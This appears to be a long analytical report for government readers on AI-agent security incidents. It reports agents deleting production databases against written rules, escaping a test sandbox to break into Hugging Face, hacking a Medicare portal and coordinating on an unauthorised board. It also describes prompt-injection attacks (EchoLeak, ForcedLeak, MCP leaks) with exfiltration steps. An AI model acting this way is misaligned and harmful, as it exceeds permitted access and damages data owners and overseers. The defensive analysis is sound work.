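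In March, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting to discuss it. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that case had followed inaccurate advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. It has also said publicly that the cause was "unrelated to AI" (Fortune, 2026). Even in the account that gives AI the larger role, a person made the change, so this incident is weak evidence about agents with write access.

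### What the cases have in common

The Kiro entries in this table rely on Amazon's own account.

| Case | Credential broader than the task? | Test and production separate? | Could the same credential delete the backups? | Human approval required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, it could change live data during a freeze | No, they shared a database | Unknown, but the rollback worked | Only by written instruction |
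| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, a token for web domains covered the whole account | Yes, but the token worked in both | Yes, according to Crane; Railway says they only looked unavailable | Only by written instruction |
| Amazon Kiro, December 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Kiro asks by default, but peer review became mandatory only afterwards |

All three agents had more access than their tasks needed. At Replit and PocketOS, the users had also written rules against what the agent did, but nothing else in the system enforced them. Crane's project rules and Cursor's built-in instructions were both text for the same model to follow, so it is unsurprising that they failed together.

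In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 also mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how the AI reported its mistake"). The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data. PocketOS and Lemkin were luckier than many others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damaged or leaked files, found that the loss was partly or wholly permanent in 40% of the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible.

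Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that agents often fail to recognize hazards. After each tool result, the researchers added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the production database. Harm fell for all five models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell to 2%. When they restated a rule, most of the harm remained. But someone has to know about a hazard to write such a warning, and Crane did not know what the token could do.

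### Would a careless employee have done the same?

Amazon argues that the Kiro incident could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about PocketOS, where the API treated the agent's request like one from any other program with a valid token. In both cases, the system was vulnerable before the agent used it.

This objection is largely right about the causes. An engineer who ran tests on the wrong database would also have erased it, and a faulty script could have deleted the PocketOS volume as easily as the agent did. Separate databases and narrower credentials would protect against mistakes by engineers, scripts and agents. Experiments by Wang and colleagues also support the objection. The researchers rebuilt 96 incidents, some in more than one version, and ran five current models on each version with and without the cause given in the original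 report. The models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with that cause and in at most 1% without it.

But agents expose these weaknesses in ways an employee probably wouldn't. An engineer with a login problem in staging could have searched unrelated files for a token and used it to delete storage, but most would have asked a colleague first. Abdelwahab says that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and get help, whereas agents tend to keep going, which can make things worse. Railway sells tools to make agents safer, so it benefits from this argument, but the PocketOS case fits his description.

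The same mistake may also recur at many companies, because they use the same few models. Wang and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, so switching vendors may not help much.

This evidence doesn't show that agents are more careless than people. Wang and colleagues tested no engineers, so their results include no human error rate. A fair comparison would give agents and engineers the same task, credentials and hidden hazard.

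### What the reports leave out

Some incidents that the press blames on agents had other causes. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, covered the reported deletion of a season of a Swedish reality competition, but according to Wang and colleagues, the broadcaster's investigation found human error. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident reports against the most detailed sources they could find, corrected 76 and found 2 that the sources contradicted. In November 2026, outages hit the National Security Agency and several large American banks. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, traces them to botched patches, which overstretched staff were installing because AI tools had uncovered so many security flaws. There is no sign that an agent with access to the systems caused the outages.

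Official catalogs can also be wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs an incident monitor whose AI-generated summary of the Replit case lists "permanent data loss", even though Lemkin recovered the data. The entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), has a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

Most of what is known about these cases comes from people with something at stake. Crane had angry customers and had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his post. Railway and Replit wanted to keep their customers, and Amazon sells Kiro. Details that go against the source's own interest are more reliable, such as Railway's admission that its setup process led customers to the broadest token.

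The catalogs differ on how often an attacker is involved. Wang and colleagues studied 72 incidents with real-world harm, and 62 of them (86%) had no attacker. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera found no outside attacker in 188 of 344 cases (55%). *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) puts the share without an attacker at 47%, or 87 of the 184 records with real harm. Each group searched different sources and used its own definition of an incident, so the differences may have little to do with the agents themselves.

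These catalogs can't provide a failure rate either. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to calculate one, because it contains only disclosed events. A company that restores a database from backup has little reason to disclose the incident, while Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. Wang and colleagues built each test around a hazard that had already caused trouble, so their 18% to 33% isn't a rate for everyday use. Calculating a real rate would require counting all the tasks that agents complete with this kind of access. Crane told ABC News that he still plans to use AI every day, but incident catalogs won't include the tasks that go well.

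## Case reports of attackers who reached data through connected AI tools

The agents at Replit and PocketOS caused damage without an attacker. Press coverage of attacks tends to group together three kinds of events that prove different things. Criminals have stolen company records through AI products that held logins to those records. Researchers have shown that planted text could make an assistant leak private data, and vendors have changed their products in response. Security firms have used AI agents to break into AI companies that pay outsiders to find flaws. A demonstration proves only that a leak was possible, so it shouldn't count as a theft.

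### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many clients connected Drift to Salesforce, the online database where they keep customer contacts, sales and support cases. A client approved the connection once, and Drift stored an OAuth token that let it log in again without further approval.

From August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, an attacker used those stored tokens to copy the clients' data, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Larsen, Lin and colleagues work in Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks the attacker as UNC6395. The attacker counted the records in various parts of clients' databases and exported large volumes of them. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700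 potentially affected organizations, some of which may have lost no data.

Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mostly wanted credentials rather than the customer records themselves. They saw the attacker search the stolen data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers often paste such things into support cases. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that was among the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. One stolen token for a chat tool could therefore lead an attacker to systems that the tool had never connected to.

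CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline. That is accurate, but the attacker did not have to fool the chatbot. Salesloft later said that the attacker had access to its GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June 2025, and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. The thefts would have succeeded even if the model had refused every malicious instruction, and a calendar plug-in without AI would have exposed the same records if it had held the same tokens.

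Salesforce's core platform had no flaw either, according to Larsen and colleagues. It received valid tokens and returned the data they covered. The failure was in the connection, because Salesloft held long-lived tokens that gave access to hundreds of other companies' databases, and someone stole them.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. The attacker had gained access at least 12 days earlier. On August 28, Google warned that the theft also affected Drift's other connections and told clients to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. On August 9, the attacker had used tokens for Drift's email product to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

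The email thefts also show the value of a narrow token. The attacker could read only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company. Although the attacker deleted the query jobs, this didn't affect the logs, so companies could still check them for signs of what had been taken.

### Similar thefts in 2026

Klue helps sales teams compare their products with competitors'. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, describes it as an AI-powered platform. Klue's product could connect to services including Salesforce, Google Drive, SharePoint, Slack and Zoom. On June 12, 2026, Klue detected an intruder who called themselves "Icarus". According to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, Icarus entered Klue's back-end with a compromised service-account credential and stole clients' OAuth tokens. Icarus used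 the theft to extort the affected organizations.

Klue first told its clients about the breach privately. It confirmed the breach publicly a week later, after outside security companies had started publishing reports (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). The victims included Huntress and Tanium. Both sell security products and presumably understood the danger better than most buyers, but a client can't protect a token stored on a vendor's server.

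In *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (Smith), Klue's chief executive describes improvements the company made after the breach, including a list of approved automated steps that may run when Klue builds its software. This list makes another break-in less likely, but it doesn't reduce what a thief could open with a client's token.

Security firms expect more of these thefts. Salesforce Ben reports that attackers exploited the Salesforce connections of two other vendors, Salesloft and Gainsight, before Klue. It quotes the security company ReliaQuest, which calls the method "repeatable, effective, and now widely adopted".

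The attackers' identity is less clear. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes all three thefts to one gang, ShinyHunters, and counts up to 700 victims over about a year. But Google uses a separate label for the Drift attacker and had already counted more than 700 potential victims from Drift alone. According to the brief, the thefts are hard to spot because the attackers used Salesforce's ordinary APIs, which made their requests look like normal traffic. Microsoft has since added closer monitoring of connected apps to one of its security products, with a risk score for each app.

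An employee acting alone can also create this kind of exposure. In April 2026, an attacker reached Vercel, a company that hosts websites, through Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. According to Vercel's bulletin, the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then their Vercel account, and went on to decrypt "non-sensitive" environment variables, which are settings that a hosted application reads when it runs.

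Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading the value back later. A "non-sensitive" variable is one without that mark, and it can still contain a password if the customer never changed the setting.

Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers have been collecting AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running a language model on someone else's account and leaving the victim with the bill. Headlines also call the Salesloft incident "AI-linked", but there the attackers used stolen tokens to reach clients' stored records.

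### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that attackers could exploit without stealing a token. Copilot answers questions about an employee's work by searching their email and files for relevant passages and adding them to the model's input. The input therefore mixes trusted and untrusted text, which makes indirect prompt injection possible.

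The untrusted text was an ordinary email from outside the company. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine documents and follow the instructions in it. The attack could reach any private data that Copilot could retrieve for that employee, which could include email, stored files and Teams chats.

Copilot's answer could leak data by including the web address of an image, with private text added to the address. The employee's browser would request the image automatically, sending the text to the attacker. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open a link or even read the email, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that brought the email up.

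Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, a rule that removed outside links, and a list of addresses from which the browser could load images. Aim got past all three with one email. The filter missed the email, which read as though it were addressed to a person, and one of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward the request. Using several imperfect defenses can still be worthwhile, even though they failed in this case.

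Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Because the company explained little about the fix, outsiders can't easily tell whether it blocked only the route Aim had found or made Copilot better at keeping outside email separate from private files.

### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

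In September 2025, the security company Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents that work with customer records. The untrusted text came from a public web form where potential customers leave contact details and a short message. The form saved the message to the database like any other, and the agent read it when an employee asked it to handle the new inquiry.

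The agent could then follow instructions in the message and look up other records it had permission to query, such as other customers' contact details. A request for an image carried the data out in its web address, as in EchoLeak. Salesforce allowed such requests only to approved domains, but one approved domain's registration had expired. Noma bought that domain for about $5 while it was still on Salesforce's approved list.

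Salesforce regained control of the domain and began allowing its agents to send data only to a list of trusted addresses. This fix is easier to assess than Microsoft's because it restricts where data can go. The agent can still read and obey a malicious message. If it can also send email or update a record that an outsider can see, each of those abilities needs its own limit.

### Database and code leaks through MCP

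In July 2025, the security company General Analysis ran a demonstration whose setup most closely resembles the systems that government teams have been building. It used the MCP server of Supabase, a database hosting company. The researchers set up a customer-support application where customers could write tickets and read the replies. A developer connected a coding agent to the database and asked it to show the latest tickets.

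One of the tickets contained instructions for the agent. The agent followed them, read a private table of access tokens and wrote the tokens into the ticket's conversation, where the attacker could see them by reloading the page. The tokens reached the attacker through the support application itself, so no data went to a suspicious address.

The database had a rule limiting who could see which rows. Human support staff couldn't have opened the private table, nor could an agent with their permissions. But the developer's agent used a service account that bypassed the rule. General Analysis built the application for the demonstration, so the result doesn't show how many real developers use such an account.

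Supabase responded by encouraging developers to use read-only access. That would have blocked this leak because the agent could not have written in the ticket, though it could still have read the private table. Supabase also began to surround query results with a warning to the model not to follow instructions in the data. One of its engineers reported that the demonstrated attack then stopped working, but described the changes as mitigations, not a solution. A model may still ignore the warning, while the database enforces the read-only setting.

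Using the user's own token would not necessarily have prevented the leak. In May 2025, Invariant Labs, a company that studied agent security, showed a similar leak through GitHub's MCP server. The user asked an agent to look at the reports posted about a public project. One report contained instructions to collect information from the user's private projects and publish it in the public one, and the agent followed them.

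The user had permission for every read and write in that case. Invariant recommended that an agent work with only one project per session. GitHub has since added an optional mode for public projects, in which the server doesn't show the agent text written by people who lack permission to change the project. This removes much of the untrusted input, but also many reports from ordinary users, which a developer may want the agent to read.

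### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had used flaws in third-party business software to get into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). The account comes from a draft report by Cathedral that the Washington Post reviewed.

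Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. People chose the target and sent the agents in, unlike in the Hugging Face intrusion earlier in the year, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. For security reasons, Cathedral has not named the software, so it is unclear whether the connection it exploited belonged to an AI product or whether only the attackers used AI.

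Anthropic confirmed the break-in but described it as smaller. It said Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records, but could not reach source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations. It also said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours therefore probably don't cover the whole effort.

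The fullest account of the dispute is in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) ("AI startup Cathedral, founded by former DOGE members, says it breached Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours"), a Chinese news site's retelling of the Post's report. Cathedral argued that the case showed a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defenses around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the program's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral answered that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

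Both companies can be partly right about how serious the incident was. Pay records and private messages are a significant loss for any employer, and some of the messages discussed advanced AI models. But a thief with those records couldn't run or copy Claude. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He concluded that Cathedral had found a major problem, that connected third-party applications are hard for everyone to manage, and that Anthropic could have done better.

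Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That is to its credit, although it is unclear how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic disabled the business software until the vendor confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

The argument about legitimacy is harder to judge from outside because it depends on what the program allowed and on a full record of what Cathedral's agents did, and the public doesn't have that record. Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, so an alarming report helps advertise its products. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly had a part in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic needs customers to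 trust it with their data.

A similar intrusion at OpenAI caused much less argument. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* says the intruders were researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* ("Researchers used Anthropic's Claude to hack OpenAI"), says the team got in on July 25 through a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software behind OpenAI's community forum. The team combined two critical flaws to get into several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and used those accounts to reach company software. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 under its own bug bounty and said it had fixed the problems.

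An employee's chatbot account used to contain little more than old conversations. Once the employee connects it to work systems, anyone who takes over the account may also be able to use those connections.

### Comparing the points of failure

| Case | Point of failure | Did anyone trick a model? | What the intruder could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Tokens stolen from a vendor | No | Clients' Salesforce data and a few email accounts |
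| Klue, June 2026 | Service-account credential, then clients' tokens | No | Clients' sales records |
| Vercel, April 2026 | AI tool used by one employee | No sign of it | Environment variables not marked sensitive |
| EchoLeak | Hijacked model | Yes | Data that Copilot could retrieve for the employee |
| ForcedLeak | Hijacked model and an expired domain | Yes | Customer records open to the agent |
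| Supabase demonstration | Hijacked model with an overly powerful credential | Yes | The whole database |
| GitHub demonstration | Hijacked model | Yes | The user's private projects |
| Cathedral and Anthropic | Flawed third-party software | No sign of it | Parts of the sales, HR and IT systems |
| Hacktron and OpenAI | Flawed forum software | No sign of it | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and some company software |

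In these cases, only researchers are known to have tricked a model, and they did so in demonstrations. Prompt injection may also be happening outside demonstrations without being noticed, because a single answer from a hijacked assistant can look like normal use. Bulk theft is easier to detect, since the export leaves traces in database logs and an extortionist announces it. Still, criminals don't need to experiment with a model's behavior when they can steal working keys to hundreds of companies from one vendor's server.

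The failures also need different fixes. Salesloft and Salesforce could stop the Drift thefts by revoking tokens, but a hijacked model uses a valid connection that its owner wants to keep. Making models more resistant to planted text would not have protected Klue's clients.

### Which failures would carry over to a federal agency

Token theft would carry over most easily to federal agencies, especially through contractors. Even if an agency protects its own database well, it may depend on a company that runs its call center or processes its forms. If that company keeps agency records in Salesforce and connects an AI sales or support tool, the tool's vendor may hold a token that gives access to those records. The agency may never have heard of the vendor. It would need to know which outside companies hold such tokens, what each token gives access to, and who can revoke it at short notice.

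The Klue incident matters to federal agencies because they use security software from Tanium, one of the victims. The intruder got Tanium's sales data but, as far as is publicly known, did not gain a way into agencies' computers. However, a security company's sales records can reveal which products a customer uses and whom to contact there, which would help someone plan a more convincing attack.

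Token theft also complicates the advice to let an agent act with each user's own token instead of a shared service account. If a contractor stores thousands of user tokens in one place, a thief who gets in can take them all, as happened with Drift's clients. An agency needs tokens that have narrow permissions and expire quickly, and preferably a contractor that deletes them when each task ends.

The hijacked-model cases apply closely to government work. A company worried about ForcedLeak could take down its web form or keep its agent away from the messages, but a government agency has to accept and read claims, complaints and records requests from anyone. Many of these contain long passages of free text. If an AI agent reads them and can also open other people's files, the conditions are the same as in the Salesforce and Supabase demonstrations.

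Some agencies have stricter networks than most companies. A network that blocks requests to unknown addresses would probably have stopped the image trick in EchoLeak, unless someone had approved a service that forwards requests. It would not have stopped the Supabase leak, because the data came back in the application's own reply. A benefits website also has to reply to claimants, so the agency can't block those replies and would have to limit the agent's lookups instead.

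Flawed business software is as much a problem for agencies as for Anthropic, but the consequences could differ. Anthropic could take comfort that Cathedral had reached its personnel and sales systems but not its models. For many agencies, records about people are their most sensitive data, and separating business systems from sensitive data protects less when the business systems hold those records.

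A Trump administration official told the Post that three federal agencies had recently signed cybersecurity contracts with Cathedral. If Anthropic's complaint is correct, those agencies have hired a firm that didn't fully report what its agents did in someone else's network, though Cathedral says it found a serious weakness and limited what it looked at. An agency that keeps its own tamper-proof logs of a contractor's agents could use them to check such conflicting accounts.

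## Records of AI agents entering or probing systems uninvited

Cathedral's staff chose Anthropic as a target before they sent their agents in. In 2026, researchers also found traces of agents that tried to break into websites while looking up ordinary facts, although nobody appears to have asked them to attack anything. The fullest public evidence comes from Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI systems behave. Its researchers searched the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request, and urlquery.net, which checks web addresses for security threats. Both services had kept copies of requests that agents sent through them.

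On June 17, 2026, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights statistics about schools, according to *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). One request was an attempt at SQL injection, a type of database attack. It failed, and the researchers call it rudimentary. In the 40 seconds before it, the agents sent a series of odd inputs, but the researchers couldn't tell what those were for.

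Agents also sent 899 requests to the collection search at Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9. It seems they were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attack attempts, which apparently failed too.

### Inferring the task and the operator

Transluce had the requests, but not the agents' instructions or written reasoning. It inferred the Education Department task from a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set that Google released to test how well AI systems find obscure facts online. The question names the department's website and asks which of four states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–2018. The agents' requests used the website's codes for that school year, that kind of bullying and those four states. The agents were therefore probably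 taking a search test that did not call for hacking.

More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag that began with "oai", and 99.6% of those requests used some combination of the same codes. The match with the question is strong evidence of what the agents' task was, since few people would want those exact figures thousands of times. The tag looks like short for OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence of who ran the agents because anyone can add such a tag to a web request.

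A week earlier, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, had described three more failed attempts. They linked two of these to a large group of agents that OpenAI has publicly confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. Their confidence varies a good deal from one episode to the next:

| Target | Dates in 2026 | Transluce's view of the link to OpenAI |
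|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | May 25–26 | No direct link |
| Data USA, a public statistics site | May 28 | Linked to the confirmed group |
| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
| US Department of Education | June 17 | Agents appear to come from OpenAI |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 | Linked to the confirmed group |

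In the three episodes from the earlier report, the agents turned to attacks only after normal ways of getting the data had failed. On March 6, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics showed the same persistence, moving from a plain request to increasingly elaborate workarounds. Weaker traces of this behavior date from November 2025. Cable and colleagues think the agents may have learned it over one or more training runs, but they say the evidence doesn't prove it.

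Both reports cover only traffic that passed through a service with public records. An agent that contacted a website directly, or through a service that keeps no records, would not appear in either. Transluce can't rule out that some attempts succeeded by another route. Agencies may also have trouble finding the missing visits in their own logs, which would probably list the archive as the visitor.

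### Public data, improper means

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and had accessed Census Bureau data. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the company found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to SEC data. Reuters' *OpenAI’s models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) also describes the information as public.

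Transluce revealed the attempt on the Education Department, and OpenAI said only that it was reviewing Transluce's report. The department told the Associated Press that its own reviews had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". The department has an interest in saying so, but it can also see its own servers, which Transluce can't, and the two accounts agree.

Collecting data can be improper even when the data is public. Transluce found that agents had used government websites in unintended ways and had sometimes broken explicit usage policies. The websites belonged to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the SEC, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and agencies in five states, though Transluce could not clearly trace all of this activity to OpenAI. An agency that publishes a dataset may reasonably object to 200,000 automated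 requests in a day, because they use computing power and can slow the website for other users. Transluce has found no case in its two datasets of an agent reaching information that wasn't already public.

The word "infiltrated" in the headline *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) doesn't fit the US evidence, because reading a public page isn't infiltration and the known attempt to go further failed. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) is more exact.

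Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, found that agents had accessed data from 55 targeted websites between March and September, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data was public, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). The firm's own report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), also describes successful access to staging environments, which are test copies that organizations normally keep for their staff and that may contain nothing sensitive. Majid and colleagues say that public information alone can't rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' tactics left records erased or out of reach. They spent 48 hours on the investigation, and their company sells this kind of work.

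### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's research team asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicines. On June 19, after failing to get the information it needed from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. It retrieved both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

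In an email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It had needed no account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. The test file is the most worrying item because it means the agent could write to the server as well as read from it.

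It took both sides a long time to notice. Documents that the government tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out day by day, give this sequence:

- **June 19:** The agent enters the portal.
- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
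- **September 10:** OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **September 11:** Staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15:** Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability exists.

The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials heard nine days after the email. In the meantime, on July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice about the risks of AI agents that discussed OpenAI's intrusion into an American company. An OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government server five weeks before the notice.

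Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticized how long OpenAI had taken to report it. He ordered an urgent review that would also consider whether to involve the police. The criticism is fair, but the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email were only part of the delay. For almost eight weeks before that, neither the company nor the agency seems to have known that anything had happened.

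### The Hugging Face intrusion

The American company in the Australian notice was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws in test software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the open internet, but OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that they had got out and, without being told to attack Hugging Face, entered its systems because they guessed that the test answers might be stored there.

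The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and picked up credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. These details come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) confirmed with the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud company, that the agents had also entered a customer's application. OpenAI found that the agents had also used accounts on four outside services with publicly exposed login details. The agents would have looked like the accounts' rightful owners to those services.

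The intrusion gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the answer they were looking for but believed the test would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. The difficulty of the tasks also played a part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the intrusion. The agents in Transluce's records had also escalated when they struggled with a task, although their questions were about schools and statistics.

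*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes agents that used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attack over several days. According to OpenAI, some agents that came across the board declined to join in. Two METR staff members conducted the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

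OpenAI's accounts of how it noticed the activity are not fully consistent. In July it wrote that its security team had discovered it internally. But according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone notified the FBI. OpenAI's August timeline is closer to that second account. Hugging Face detected the intruders, stopped them and went public on July 16, and OpenAI's alert came on July 19. An internal team at OpenAI had seen agents using the internet without permission as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't understand what that meant.

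OpenAI restricted access to the research model that had led the intrusion and delayed some of its training runs. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company had the monitors in July but wasn't running them on that test.

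Techlore's *OpenAI's Hacking Story Got Worse*, a secondhand account, reports that Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had accessed three companies' systems, and that two of the companies didn't know until Anthropic told them. A volunteer post listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes models from MiniMax, Zhipu (the developer of GLM) and xAI trying to get around registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs. The post doesn't establish that any of them succeeded.

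### Forecasts of a federal breach

In August, before any of the government cases were public, former officials and security experts predicted that an agent would get into a federal system by accident. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports their views from two hacker conferences in Las Vegas. They pointed to old networks, poorly separated systems and the government's dependence on contractors. Leslie Nielsen of Mimecast said contractors may keep their federal and commercial systems apart, but that the same employees often use both.

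Ellen Boehm of Keyfactor estimated a 70% chance of a comparable federal incident. The article gives no timeframe or method for this estimate, so it is best read as "likely". Nielsen expected such an incident to happen. Michael Leland of Island thought civilian agencies with weaker defenses were "very much at risk".

Most of these people have a commercial interest in the subject. Mimecast sells email security, Keyfactor sells digital identity products and Island sells a secure browser for companies. Bob Ackerman, who said that organizations are fooling themselves if they think they have AI under control, invests in security startups. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, now works for Merlin Group, which backs and distributes security products. Retired general Paul Nakasone, who called the Hugging Face intrusion "an inflection point", sits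 on OpenAI's board. Readers can't check whether the one former official who spoke anonymously has a similar interest.

Costello's scenario still deserves attention because the agent could be an agency's own. An agency could authorize an agent to test its defenses, and the agent could end up in a neighboring system. Nextgov/FCW connects this risk to agencies' growing use of agents and mentions GSA's hackathon, which is confined to sandboxes.

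Several of the same experts said that agents have not made existing defenses obsolete. The Hugging Face agents had stolen credentials, looked for exposed systems and moved between connected machines, as human intruders have done for years. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said that such an attack would not be very different from one by a person at a keyboard. David Weston of Microsoft said that everyone needs to follow the same fundamentals, whatever the target. Both work for companies that sell such defenses, so this view also serves commercial interests.

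Some of the flaws that the agents exploited were previously unknown, and agencies can't install a fix before one exists. Separating systems and narrowing credentials would still limit how far an intruder could get. Speed is a harder problem, because an agent can test one route after another without a break and may keep going when a person would have decided that the target wasn't worth the effort. An agency that reads its security mailbox once a day would struggle to respond in time.

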